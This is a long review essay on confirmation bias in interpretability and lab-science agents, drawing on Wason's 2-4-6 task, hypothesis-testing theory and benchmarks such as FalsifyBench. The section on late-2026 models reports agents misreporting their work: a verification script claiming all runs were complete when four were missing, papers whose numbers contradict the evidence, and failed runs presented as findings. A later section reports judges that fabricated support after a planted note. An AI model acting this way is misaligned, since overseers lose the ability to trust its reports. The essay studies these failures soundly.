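The one-shot system used the same language model as the agent, but it received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each component in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched every explanation to one of the published descriptions for the component's circuit. The agent designed its own prompts as it went and made 6,382 tool calls over three complete runs. It showed no consistent advantage over the one-shot system, and neither system consistently matched the human analyses.

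An agent that never changed its mind would produce this result, but so would one that had enough evidence at the start, and this agent did start with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. The grading was also too coarse to reward small improvements. The published account of the greater-than circuit has only two groups of components, so a random guess would be right half the time, and a sharper explanation would raise the score only if it moved the component into the other group.

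The transcripts are more encouraging than the scores. For a component that seemed to handle giving, the agent wrote a prompt ending "Sarah talked to" to test whether the behaviour depended on giving. It wrote another about a company and its client to test whether the component needed people. Either test could have shown that its current explanation was too narrow. Haklay and colleagues regard this ability to test explanations as a real advantage over the one-shot system, which cannot run tests, and they point out that comparing final answers does not measure it.

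The comparison is also harder because Claude may remember published findings. When Haklay and colleagues asked it directly about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number, with the function of each, without running any experiments. During the investigation it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. Its answers were still imperfect, even though it knew the published findings. On the task about boxes, it did not say it knew the published work, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone. A final answer that matches the agent's first hypothesis could therefore reflect recall or a good guess as easily as bias.

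To find out whether the systems used their evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They shuffled the values in each experimental result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α runs from 0, where the evidence is intact, to 1, where none of the real evidence remains. Accuracy on the Mary-and-John task hardly changed at moderate noise, but it fell substantially for both systems once α passed 0.7.

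Haklay and colleagues give two possible explanations for the flat stretch at moderate noise. The systems may have filled the gaps from memory, or they may still have been able to see the pattern through the noise. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on "Mary". At α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps about 36%, and some random word receives about 54%. One prompt would be misleading, but over ten prompts the correct name would stand out every time while the random word changed, so a careful reader could identify the pattern without relying on memory.

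The fall above 0.7 shows that the agent was not merely reciting, since noise would not affect pure recitation. The agent therefore used some of its evidence, but it could still have had confirmation bias. An agent that accepts favourable results and discounts contrary ones would also do worse when its evidence turned to noise. The fall also does not show that the agent learned anything from its later rounds, because the one-shot system, which has no later rounds, declined too.

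One case counts modestly in the agent's favour. Earlier researchers had labelled a head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. It is unknown whether Claude remembered the published label, but the agent reported what it had measured, and the later check supported its report.

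### How other scientific agents treat their evidence

Comparing answers cannot show whether an agent ignored a result along the way. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed how agents reached their answers, though these agents did laboratory science instead of interpretability. They ran more than 25,000 trials in eight domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to find a hidden structure: an unknown molecule, the ions dissolved in a sample, or a network of resistors. The resistor task, which they call "circuit inference", does not involve neural network circuits, but it is similar in form to an interpretability agent's work because the agent chooses what to measure and must infer what is inside.

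Ríos-García and colleagues then sampled runs in which agents had written out their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked those that depended on each other. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for good and bad patterns. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent gathered a piece of evidence that it didn't use. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in 26%, it revised a belief after a refutation. Only 7% contained several independent tests of one hypothesis.

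These figures are poor by scientific standards, but they measure something broader than confirmation bias, because an agent counts as ignoring evidence whether the evidence supports its hypothesis or contradicts it. The breakdown by domain also fits inattention better than bias. Evidence went unused in 82% of runs on tasks with a known procedure and in 60% of runs on tasks that depended on hypotheses. If agents had been discarding results to protect a favoured explanation, one would expect the opposite, since they have little to protect in a routine simulation.

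The 26% also needs careful interpretation, because the other 74% includes runs in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis. An agent that guesses correctly and meets no contrary result has nothing to revise. If every revision after a refutation also counts as an update, then at most 29% of runs contained any update, and most of those contained one prompted by a refutation. The figures don't include the share of refuted hypotheses that the agent kept, which would matter most here.

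The labels seem fairly reliable. Sonnet 4.5 was both the annotator and one of the three models under study, which is a concern. But on 25 runs that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time, while they agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines success. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain with separate questions. They then used those abilities, the task, the length of the tool descriptions and the scaffold, meaning the prompts and code that organise the agent loop, to predict how often a run succeeded. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning.

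That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. A factor explains little variance if the researchers vary it little. The three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) differed in ability by more than five standard units in one domain, while the two scaffolds differed mainly in format. In one, the agent wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other it called tools through a structured interface. Neither scaffold forced the agent to list rival explanations or look for contrary evidence. The 1.5% is therefore a fair estimate of how much that choice of format matters for success, but weak evidence about the effect of a loop built to prevent confirmation bias.

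A second experiment came closer to such a loop. Before a new run, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run into the agent's history, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. On some of the procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise performance above the baseline. On tasks that involved identifying molecules and ions or planning chemical syntheses, the agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two of a successful run.

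The replays of failed runs are more relevant to anchoring, because an agent that clings to a bad start should do worse after inheriting one. The failed openings had little effect in the procedural tasks, but those tasks involve few hypotheses to cling to. The researchers do report some degradation from failed runs under both scaffolds. The inherited hypothesis could be the reason, but so could the evidence that comes with it, or any budget or sample the opening used up.

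### Models of late 2026

GPT-4V and Claude Haiku 4.5 are far behind the best models of late 2026, so agents built on newer models may not share the faults of MAIA and of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. Recent tests of models on scientific work suggest that some related faults remain, with large differences between models.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked each of nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems, one per problem. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions for success set by the scientists who had proposed the problems. The researchers read 64 of the agents' work records by hand. In 58, they found what they call lenient self-verification, in which the agent took a limited check as proof that a broader requirement was met, or accepted a result despite contradictory evidence. In 34, the agent recognised a shortfall but documented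 it or carried on instead of fixing it.

In an example of the first problem, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments in two settings but scheduled some of them in only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but based the program on the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments were missing. This closely resembles choosing a test that a favoured explanation is bound to pass, except that the belief being tested was that the work was finished. A programming mistake or a simple drive to complete the task would look the same.

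In the example of the second problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it on the full dataset and on three further materials. It acknowledged this and, after substantial attempts to improve the method, stopped searching for something better and wrote the paper anyway. This is a failure of persistence more than of judgement, because the agent did not misread the evidence, and an agent protecting a favoured conclusion would have hidden or excused the bad results.

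Lee and colleagues' automatic grading found large differences between models. Some reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 14 of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers, in 5 papers by its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, and in none by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its own result deserves some caution. Within a given agent, running time had no measurable association with the quality of the paper.

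GPT-6 Astra can still misinterpret a result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), by staff at the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. An interpretability agent would make the same kind of mistake if it counted a test that had failed to run as evidence that a feature was inactive. The pilot alone does not show whether GPT-6 Astra preferred the more interesting explanation or never considered that the budget was too small.

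In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, and on research tasks the models relied on their first attempts. That habit resembles stopping at the first explanation that fits, though it could also be a way of saving effort. Neither Epoch AI's tests nor Lee and colleagues' involved explaining part of a neural network.

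### Planting the first belief

The surest way to establish that an agent holds on to early explanations is to control its first explanation. Rott Shaham and colleagues, Parkhamchuk and Payne, and Haklay and colleagues all let the agent form its own, so it is unclear whether an agent keeps its first explanation because the explanation is good or because the agent is unduly attached to it. Someone may have run the controlled experiment elsewhere, or a version that reverses the data halfway through, but the evidence against these particular agents is observational.

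The closest controlled evidence comes from language models that judge other agents' work. Like an interpretability agent, such a judge can inspect the environment with tools, so it doesn't have to rely on what the other agent wrote. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a false note that supposedly came from an earlier screening and was attributed to an authority. The note had no bearing on the correct verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, it overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge otherwise got right, even though the judge went on to collect decisive evidence.

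Brown and colleagues traced the changed verdicts to three kinds of failure. Some judges checked the facts, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others fabricated support for the new verdict. The rest stopped at the first sign that the note was right. Only this last failure is the behaviour that MAIA's developers described. It suggests that an early belief can make a judge stop early, at least when the belief comes from outside. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

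A judge may defer to a note from an authority because the training of language models rewards following instructions and trusting the people who give them. An agent's own first hypothesis carries no such authority. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with hidden and visible answers shows that a model's own earlier choice can also make it less likely to change its answer, but the experiment used questions about the latitudes of cities and a single piece of advice, with no tools and no series of tests.

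The planted note does match one common situation in auditing, where a person tells the agent what to look for. Barez and colleagues describe an agent that investigates whether a model conceals a gender bias. It first trains a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the model's activations contain information about gender. It then steers the model along the direction the probe found, to test whether the model uses that information. A positive probe result is consistent with a concealed bias, but also with a model that represents gender without using it. An agent that stopped at the first corroborating sign, as some of Brown and colleagues' judges did, would report a hidden bias after the probe without running the steering test.

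## When a confirming test can expose a wrong explanation

An agent that has tested only inputs its explanation covers might still expose a mistake with one more of these confirming tests, even when no input the explanation rules out would reveal it. Other mistakes show up only when the agent tests the excluded inputs.

### The 2-4-6 task

The case for trying excluded inputs goes back to an experiment in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down three more numbers and a reason for choosing them, then learned whether the numbers fitted. Students could repeat this as often as they liked for up to 45 minutes, but had to feel highly confident before announcing a rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

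Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up in twos. One tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, and then 20, 22, 24, and was told "yes" each time. By Jhaveri and colleagues' count, only six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement, though 21 eventually found the rule.

For every triple they tried that agreed with their stated reasons, the six tried an average of 1.79 that conflicted with one of those reasons. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong averaged 0.24. The six also ran about eight tests before announcing anything, while the others ran fewer than four.

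Some students kept a rule even after hearing that it was wrong. One announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. After being told this was wrong, she tried three more triples of the same sort and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. This was the same rule reworded, much like the 45 rewordings by Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. She gave up when the time ran out.

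Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. But he had designed the task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead them.

### Five ways to be right or wrong

The students mostly chose triples they expected to fit. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls this a positive test strategy and argues that it is often a sensible way to look for mistakes.

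In interpretability, a positive test uses an input that should make the target respond if the current explanation is right, and a negative test uses one that should not. If a student thinks the rule is "going up in twos", 6, 8, 10 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one. Either kind of test can contradict the hypothesis, so a negative test is not necessarily the one most likely to prove it wrong. In the 2-4-6 task it is, but only because of the rule Wason chose.

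Let H be the set of inputs that the hypothesis covers, and R the set that fits the true rule. An input inside H but outside R refutes the hypothesis, and only a positive test can find one. An input outside H but inside R also refutes it, and only a negative test can find one. Which of these inputs exist depends on how H and R are related. Suppose the hypothesis is "going up in twos":

- H is too narrow if the true rule is "increasing numbers". Every triple that goes up in twos also increases, so positive tests always succeed. A negative test such as 2, 4, 7 refutes the hypothesis.
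- H is too broad if the true rule is "consecutive even numbers". The positive test 1, 3, 5 refutes the hypothesis. Negative tests cannot, because a triple that does not go up in twos cannot be a run of consecutive even numbers.
- H and R overlap if the true rule is "three even numbers". The positive test 1, 3, 5 refutes the hypothesis, and so does the negative test 4, 6, 2.
- H and R are disjoint if the true rule is "decreasing numbers". Every positive test fails, and some negative tests, such as 6, 4, 2, also refute the hypothesis. Nobody could be in this position in the 2-4-6 task, because 2, 4, 6 itself fits both the hypothesis and the true rule.
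- H and R are identical if the hypothesis is correct. No test refutes it, and no finite number of tests can prove it when the supply of inputs is endless.

Even when H is too narrow, a negative test is useful only if it falls inside R. A student who tries 6, 4, 2 in the original task is told "no", as "going up in twos" predicts.

An interpretability agent can be in almost any of these positions without knowing which. Take the feature that responds to "police released the video", and an agent that favours explanation A, the word "video". Two further sentences, each close to the original, are enough to separate four possibilities:

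| What the feature really responds to | Explanation A is | Positive test: "The band released the video." | Negative test: "Police released the footage." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "video" | correct | responds | silent |
| Any word for a recording | too narrow | responds | responds, refuting A |
| "Video" in reports about crime | too broad | silent, refuting A | silent |
| Recorded evidence of any kind (B) | overlapping | silent, refuting A | responds, refuting A |

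An agent that ran only the positive test would miss the error in the second row, and one that ran only the negative test would miss the error in the third. Explanation C, legal or police proceedings, predicts the same two results as B, so the agent would need another sentence to distinguish B from C. It could use "Police released the suspect", for which C predicts a response and B predicts none.

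The disjoint case can arise for features if the agent looks at individual words. The label that tied a feature for television nouns to the preposition "on" named a word that never activated the feature. Testing a single sentence about a book on a table would have counted against that label.

### Labels that are too narrow and labels that are too broad

Like the students, an agent often starts with a few examples that have more in common than the rule requires. Some labelling systems use only the examples that activate a feature most strongly. The one in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) writes each explanation from the top ten sentences. Labels made this way tend to miss weaker activations. If a feature labelled "the phrase 'so far'" also responds to "thus far" and "to date", testing more sentences that contain "so far" will not reveal this.

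Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to pets. They score four candidate explanations on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is the share of pictures fitting an explanation that also activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating pictures that also fit the explanation.

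| Explanation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An agent that writes inputs from its own explanation and checks that they activate the target measures precision. If the target responds to pets in general, the explanation "dog" therefore looks as good as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in evaluation methods that generate new inputs from an explanation. These methods favour explanations that are too specific, because the generated inputs never include everything else that activates the target.

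Explanations can also be too broad, in which case the agent needs positive tests to expose the error. Neuronpedia's label for negative contractions in "n't" failed as soon as Han and colleagues' agent ran two positive tests of it, "won't" and "don't".

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ran something close to positive tests on thousands of features. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature, but no written label, and asked it for ten new texts with the same meaning or pattern. They then measured how often the new texts activated the feature. In an autoencoder with a million features, they examined 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

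The failures do not seem to come from poorly written texts. People who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. For those 82 features, a natural description of what the examples have in common would probably be too broad, even though it scored well.

The 82 are only 6% of the high scorers, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that often stopped responding when the example was shortened, so the remaining features may have been simpler. They also mention feature absorption, a known cause of such gaps. A feature for mathematics may not respond to algebra because a more specific algebra feature responds instead. The correct explanation is then "mathematics except algebra", and an agent that believes the explanation is "mathematics"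 can find the exception only with a positive test.

It is unclear whether agents' explanations are more often too narrow or too broad, but one mistake can matter more than the other, depending on how the explanation will be used. A developer who wants to use a feature labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm can run positive tests to find harmful requests that the alarm would miss, and negative tests to find harmless text that would set it off.

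### Why rare features need near misses

Most features are active on very few tokens. If fewer than 60 of an autoencoder's 16,000 features are active on any given token, the average feature is active on fewer than one token in 250. This sparsity affects how much an agent can learn from each kind of test.

Klayman and Ha showed why with a short calculation. Suppose that the explanation and the true rule each cover a share p of all inputs. Because the two sets are the same size, the explanation wrongly includes exactly as many inputs as it wrongly leaves out. Let z₊ be the chance that a random positive test refutes the explanation, and z₋ the chance that a random negative test does. Then:

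z₊ × p = z₋ × (1 − p), so z₊ / z₋ = (1 − p) / p

If a feature responds to one sentence in 1,000, a positive test is 999 times as likely as a random negative test to expose an error. An explanation that is right about half the sentences it covers will fail about half of its positive tests, but only about one in 2,000 random negative tests. Klayman and Ha compare searching with negative tests to looking for AIDS patients among people believed not to be at risk.

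They also extended the argument to noisy results, which are closer to what an agent gets from activations. Let q be the probability that the current explanation is the best available, z the chance that a test comes out against it, and e the chance that the same test would come out against even the best explanation. The expected size of the change in q, in either direction, is 2(z − e)q. If q is 0.6, z is 0.3 and e is 0.1, a test should move the agent's confidence by 0.24 on average. For a random negative test on a rare feature, z is barely above e, so the agent should expect to learn almost nothing.

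Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, considered an investigator who must find one rule among many, most of which she has not thought of. If she could list them all, her best test would be an input that half of them cover, since either answer would eliminate half the list. She cannot choose such an input directly without the full list. But if the rules are sparse, meaning that each covers a small share of inputs, almost all the rules she has not thought of predict "no" for whatever input she tries. A "yes" would eliminate most of these and a "no" only a few, so she should favour inputs covered by the rules she has thought of.

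They simulated this with 128 random rules, each covering about a fifth of 50 possible inputs, and a learner who could consider seven rules at a time. Positive tests eliminated rules faster than negative tests. The advantage shrinks as the learner considers more of the remaining rules, and when the learner can consider all of them, the best test is again one that splits them in half.

This analysis treats the rules as independent, but an agent's rival explanations seldom are. For example, the labels "so far" and "so far, thus far or to date" give the same prediction for every sentence that contains "so far", so a positive test of the narrower label cannot distinguish between them. Positive testing works well early in the search, when the agent has thought of few of the possible explanations, but it works poorly for deciding between a narrow explanation and a slightly wider one.

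The calculation by Klayman and Ha also changes when the explanation is too narrow, because H is then smaller than R. Suppose the feature responds to one sentence in 1,000 and the explanation covers only half of those. Positive tests never fail, so the agent needs negative tests, but a random negative test finds a sentence the explanation misses only about once in 2,000 tries.

The solution is to test near misses, inputs that resemble known activating examples but fall just outside the explanation. Wason recommended the same thing in 1960, when he pointed out that a student only had to write a triple that broke the rule under test but resembled earlier successes, which did not require having a rival rule in mind. An agent can likewise take a sentence that activates the feature, remove whatever is essential according to its explanation, and keep everything else.

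"The cat slept on the sofa" is a negative test of "video", but A, B and C all predict no response, so the likelihood ratios are close to 1. "Police released the footage" is also a negative test and takes the same compute to run, but a response would be strong evidence against A.

An agent can also take inputs known to activate the feature and check whether its explanation covers them, which Klayman and Ha call a positive target test. If the explanation covers only half of the feature's activations, about half of a random sample of activating examples will show that it is too narrow, compared with one in 2,000 random negative tests. This is a good reason to draw examples from the whole range of activations, as Paulo and colleagues did. However, the method can only find cases that are in the text collection, so the agent may still have to write its own near misses.

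*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests how much an explanation's score is inflated when the negatives, passages that don't activate the feature, are chosen at random. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict which passages activated it. The score was the chance that the second model rated an activating passage above a negative, so guessing would give 0.5. For randomly chosen features in Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.833 with random negatives and 0.675 with negatives that activated a similar feature. The score was lower with the similar-feature negatives in all eight models tested.

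None of those harder passages activate the feature, so they can expose an explanation that is too broad but not one that is too narrow, such as "the phrase 'so far'". To expose an explanation that is too narrow, an agent needs passages that activate the feature even though its explanation excludes them.

### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) turns the 2-4-6 task into a word game for language models. One copy of a model acts as the oracle and is given a hidden category, such as "animal". Another copy, the player, is given three items from a narrower category inside it, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, which are all vertebrates. On each turn, the player can guess the category, or it can state its current hypothesis and propose three more items, and the oracle then answers whether those items fit. The player has 20 turns, and a wrong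 guess does not end the game.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, at 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the category in 41% of games. Extended reasoning did not always help smaller models, and GPT-5-Nano succeeded in only 12% of games.

Models that ran a larger share of positive tests succeeded less often (correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, but between 66% and 82% of those run by models without extended reasoning. In a second analysis, which compared individual games and allowed for differences between models, raising the share of positive tests by ten percentage points lowered the estimated odds of success by about a third. Mistakes by the oracle had no clear effect.

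Counting positive tests does not show whether they were poor choices, because that depends on the model's hypothesis at the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-Mini label how the hypothesis, H, related to the true category, R, at every test. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, H was too narrow on more than half of the turns. GPT-5.2-Chat had more hypotheses that partly overlapped R.

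The share of tests that conclusively refuted the player's hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to refute their hypotheses less often (the correlation was −0.94), so in this game it was negative tests that exposed mistakes.

Refuting hypotheses was not enough to win, though, because the player also has to replace a refuted hypothesis with a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat, whose rate was 50%, but GPT-5.2-Chat found more of the categories. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. Partly overlapping hypotheses were also much more common in its losses than in its wins.

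Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the game to favour negative tests and explain the design using Klayman and Ha's five relations. The opening items come from a category inside the true one, so the player usually starts with a hypothesis that is too narrow, and no positive test can refute such a hypothesis. The researchers call the share of positive tests "confirmation bias", and within the game it is a reasonable measure of wasted effort.

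The same score could be badly misleading for an interpretability agent. Two agents might start with the label "negative contractions in 'n't'" for the feature that responds only to "can't". One tries "won't", gets no activation and drops the label. The other tries ten sentences without contractions, gets no activation each time, as the label predicts, and keeps it. By FalsifyBench's measure, the first agent has a confirmation bias of 100% and the second has none.

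Negative tests are also easier to choose in the game. A player that believes the rule is "vertebrate" can try three insects, which are just outside its hypothesis, and learn that they fit. A feature's boundary is harder to guess, and the activation there may be weak instead of a clear yes or no. Similar caution applies to the number rules that Jhaveri and colleagues used, because most of them are broad too.

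The rate of conclusive refutation would be a better measure for interpretability agents, because it counts any test that could expose the mistake. Developers must know the true rule to compute this rate, so they could use it only on targets whose behaviour they already know, such as the artificial neurons built to check MAIA.

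## Asking for disconfirmation first

A developer can tell an agent to look for evidence against its own explanation before it looks for support. Psychologists have given people several versions of this advice since about 1980. Just telling people to try to prove themselves wrong has had mixed results, but giving them something specific to look for has worked much better.

### Considering the opposite

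Considering the opposite means imagining that your current judgement is wrong and looking for reasons why it might be. The idea is that people are often biased because the contrary possibility never comes to mind, rather than because they weigh it unfairly. Psychologists tested the method in two experiments in the 1980s, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair and unbiased did.

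Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the method to anchoring. They assumed that an anchor brings to mind knowledge consistent with it, so recalling inconsistent knowledge should weaken its effect. Experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the arguments offset the anchor's effect without removing it.

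An agent that favours explanation A, the word "video", could use this method when rereading its results. If it looks for reasons A might be wrong, it may notice that all its sentences were about the police, which points to explanation C. But the method only changes how the agent judges the evidence it already has, so it still needs a new test to separate A from C.

### Telling people to disconfirm

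Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tried several instructions on people doing Wason's 2-4-6 task. They easily persuaded people to use a disconfirming strategy, but these people found the rule no more efficiently than others. Teaching disconfirmation only after people had built up a strong hypothesis didn't help either. Teaching people to work with several hypotheses at every step made their performance worse. Several hypotheses may have been too many to keep in mind, which would be less of a problem for an agent that writes them down.

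Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, did find that participants solved the task significantly more often when instructed to disconfirm. They argued that the critical difference was that participants didn't learn whether a guess was right until the experiment was over. In Wason's version, people could announce a rule and hear that it was wrong, so even those who tested badly received some contrary evidence. An interpretability agent working on an unknown feature gets no such feedback, so its situation is closer to that of Gorman and Gorman's participants.

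The instruction failed again when the rule was broader. *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses* (Gorman, Stafford and Goman, 1987) replaced "increasing numbers" with "three different numbers". People told to disconfirm proposed more triples that conflicted with their hypotheses, but could not get the contrary evidence they needed. This may be because so few triples break the rule. Three whole numbers picked at random between 1 and 100 will all be different 97% of the time. A person could therefore test many unusual triples, hear "yes" almost every time and wrongly conclude that any three numbers fit, because only a triple with a repeated number would get a "no".

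### Looking for two rules

Tweney and colleagues' most successful change was to ask for two rules instead of one. In this dual-goal version, every triple is either "Dax" or "Med", and people have to discover the rule for each. Dax is Wason's original rule and Med covers everything else, so the experimenter gives the same information as before under different names. People did much better in this version. Gorman and colleagues also found a large effect with their broader rule, which 88% of people solved in the dual-goal version and 21% in the ordinary one.

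Tweney and colleagues suggested that people in the ordinary task treat a "no" as just an error, whereas in the dual-goal task they treat it as an example of something they are trying to explain. Gorman and colleagues saw people look for positive examples of Med, which forced them to test the limits of Dax. People can therefore keep their habit of running positive tests, because a positive test of one rule is a negative test of the other. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* similarly reports that people will produce negative tests when these help them reach their goal.

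Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, tested whether the new names were responsible, since "Med" sounds like a category of its own and "does not fit" sounds like a failure. The dual-goal version helped with either pair of labels, so having a second rule to find seems to matter more than its name. They also found that producing at least one descending triple, such as 6, 4, 2, accounted for the link between the instructions and success. They argued that a descending triple reveals the relevant contrast, between ascending and descending. This gives people a specific alternative to consider, whereas "everything that is not Dax" is too vague to guide a search.

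A later experiment by the same two researchers tested this idea by giving people a ready-made example of Med. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that about 75% found the rule when the example was 6, 4, 2, about 34% when it was 9, 8, 1, and about 20% when it was 4, 4, 4. The example 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in direction, while 9, 8, 1 also changes the spacing. The dual-goal method can therefore fail when people contrast the wrong features.

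For an interpretability agent, a second goal could be to explain which inputs do not activate the feature. Because a sparse feature is inactive on almost all inputs, this goal would have to be narrow, such as explaining which sentences about police evidence do not activate it.

### Thinking in opposites

Another method helps people find a useful contrast. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught people to list the properties of the starting example and test the opposite of each in turn. Someone who notices that 2, 4, 6 are even tries odd numbers. If these also fit the rule, evenness is irrelevant. The researchers explained the method with shapes to avoid giving away any property of the numbers.

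Of 60 people with the training, 47 found the rule within three attempts, compared with 22 of 60 without it. The trained people took longer, but 27 of them were right at the first attempt, compared with 3 of the others. In the trained group, 95% tried a descending triple at some point, compared with 60% of the untrained group.

The training might have worked only because it made people study the example closely. In their 2025 paper, Branchini and colleagues tested this by adding a group who listed the example's properties but not their opposites. This group succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 37% for the untrained group and 78% for the group trained to think in opposites. The opposites group also ran fewer tests before each attempt than the untrained group, so the gain came from better tests rather than more of them. However, the success counts for the opposites and untrained groups,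 47 and 22 out of 60, are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so the later result may not be an independent replication.

The method suits Wason's task particularly well because "ascending" has an obvious opposite. An agent can similarly vary the sentence "police released the video" one property at a time, replacing "police" with "a band", "video" with "statement", or "released" with "lost". But many properties have no single opposite. "Footage", "photograph" and "statement" all contrast with "video", and the agent's choice among them determines whether the test can separate A from B.

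### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Groups often appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of her own opinion, to avoid premature agreement. *how to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment that compared this with sincere dissent. Participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive, and saw prewritten arguments presented as coming from others. In some groups, one member favoured a much higher sum than the rest. Participants believed either that this was the member's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to argue for it. The dissenter made the same arguments in both cases.

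Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their original view. In their own experiment, they varied whether participants knew the advocate's real opinion, and measured the quantity and quality of the solutions participants proposed. A sincere minority led to better results than any version of the devil's advocate. An interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, offers the explanation that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

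Devil's advocacy can be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared it with dialectical inquiry, another formal way of introducing dissent, in 25 groups working on a planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

It is unclear how much of this applies to agents. A second language model told to "criticise this explanation" resembles a devil's advocate, and the first model can detect that the criticism was requested. A model that examined the feature separately and reached a different explanation would be closer to a sincere dissenter. It could also contribute different experiments, which would be useful whether or not the dissent was sincere.

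### The same instructions for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues tested two of these methods on eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without a thinking mode and counted each version separately, so their results list eleven models. Each game began with three numbers that fitted several possible rules. For example, −1, −81, −91 all end in 1, are negative and are in descending order. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the hidden rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the rule. As in Gorman and Gorman's experiment, it received no feedback on its guesses. Each model played 80 games with each prompt, and a game counted as a success if any guess was right.

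A test was compatible if the triple fit the model's current guess and incompatible if it didn't. The measure of confirmation bias was the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones, counting only tests before the first correct guess. A lower ratio means more bias. With the ordinary prompt, every model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72.

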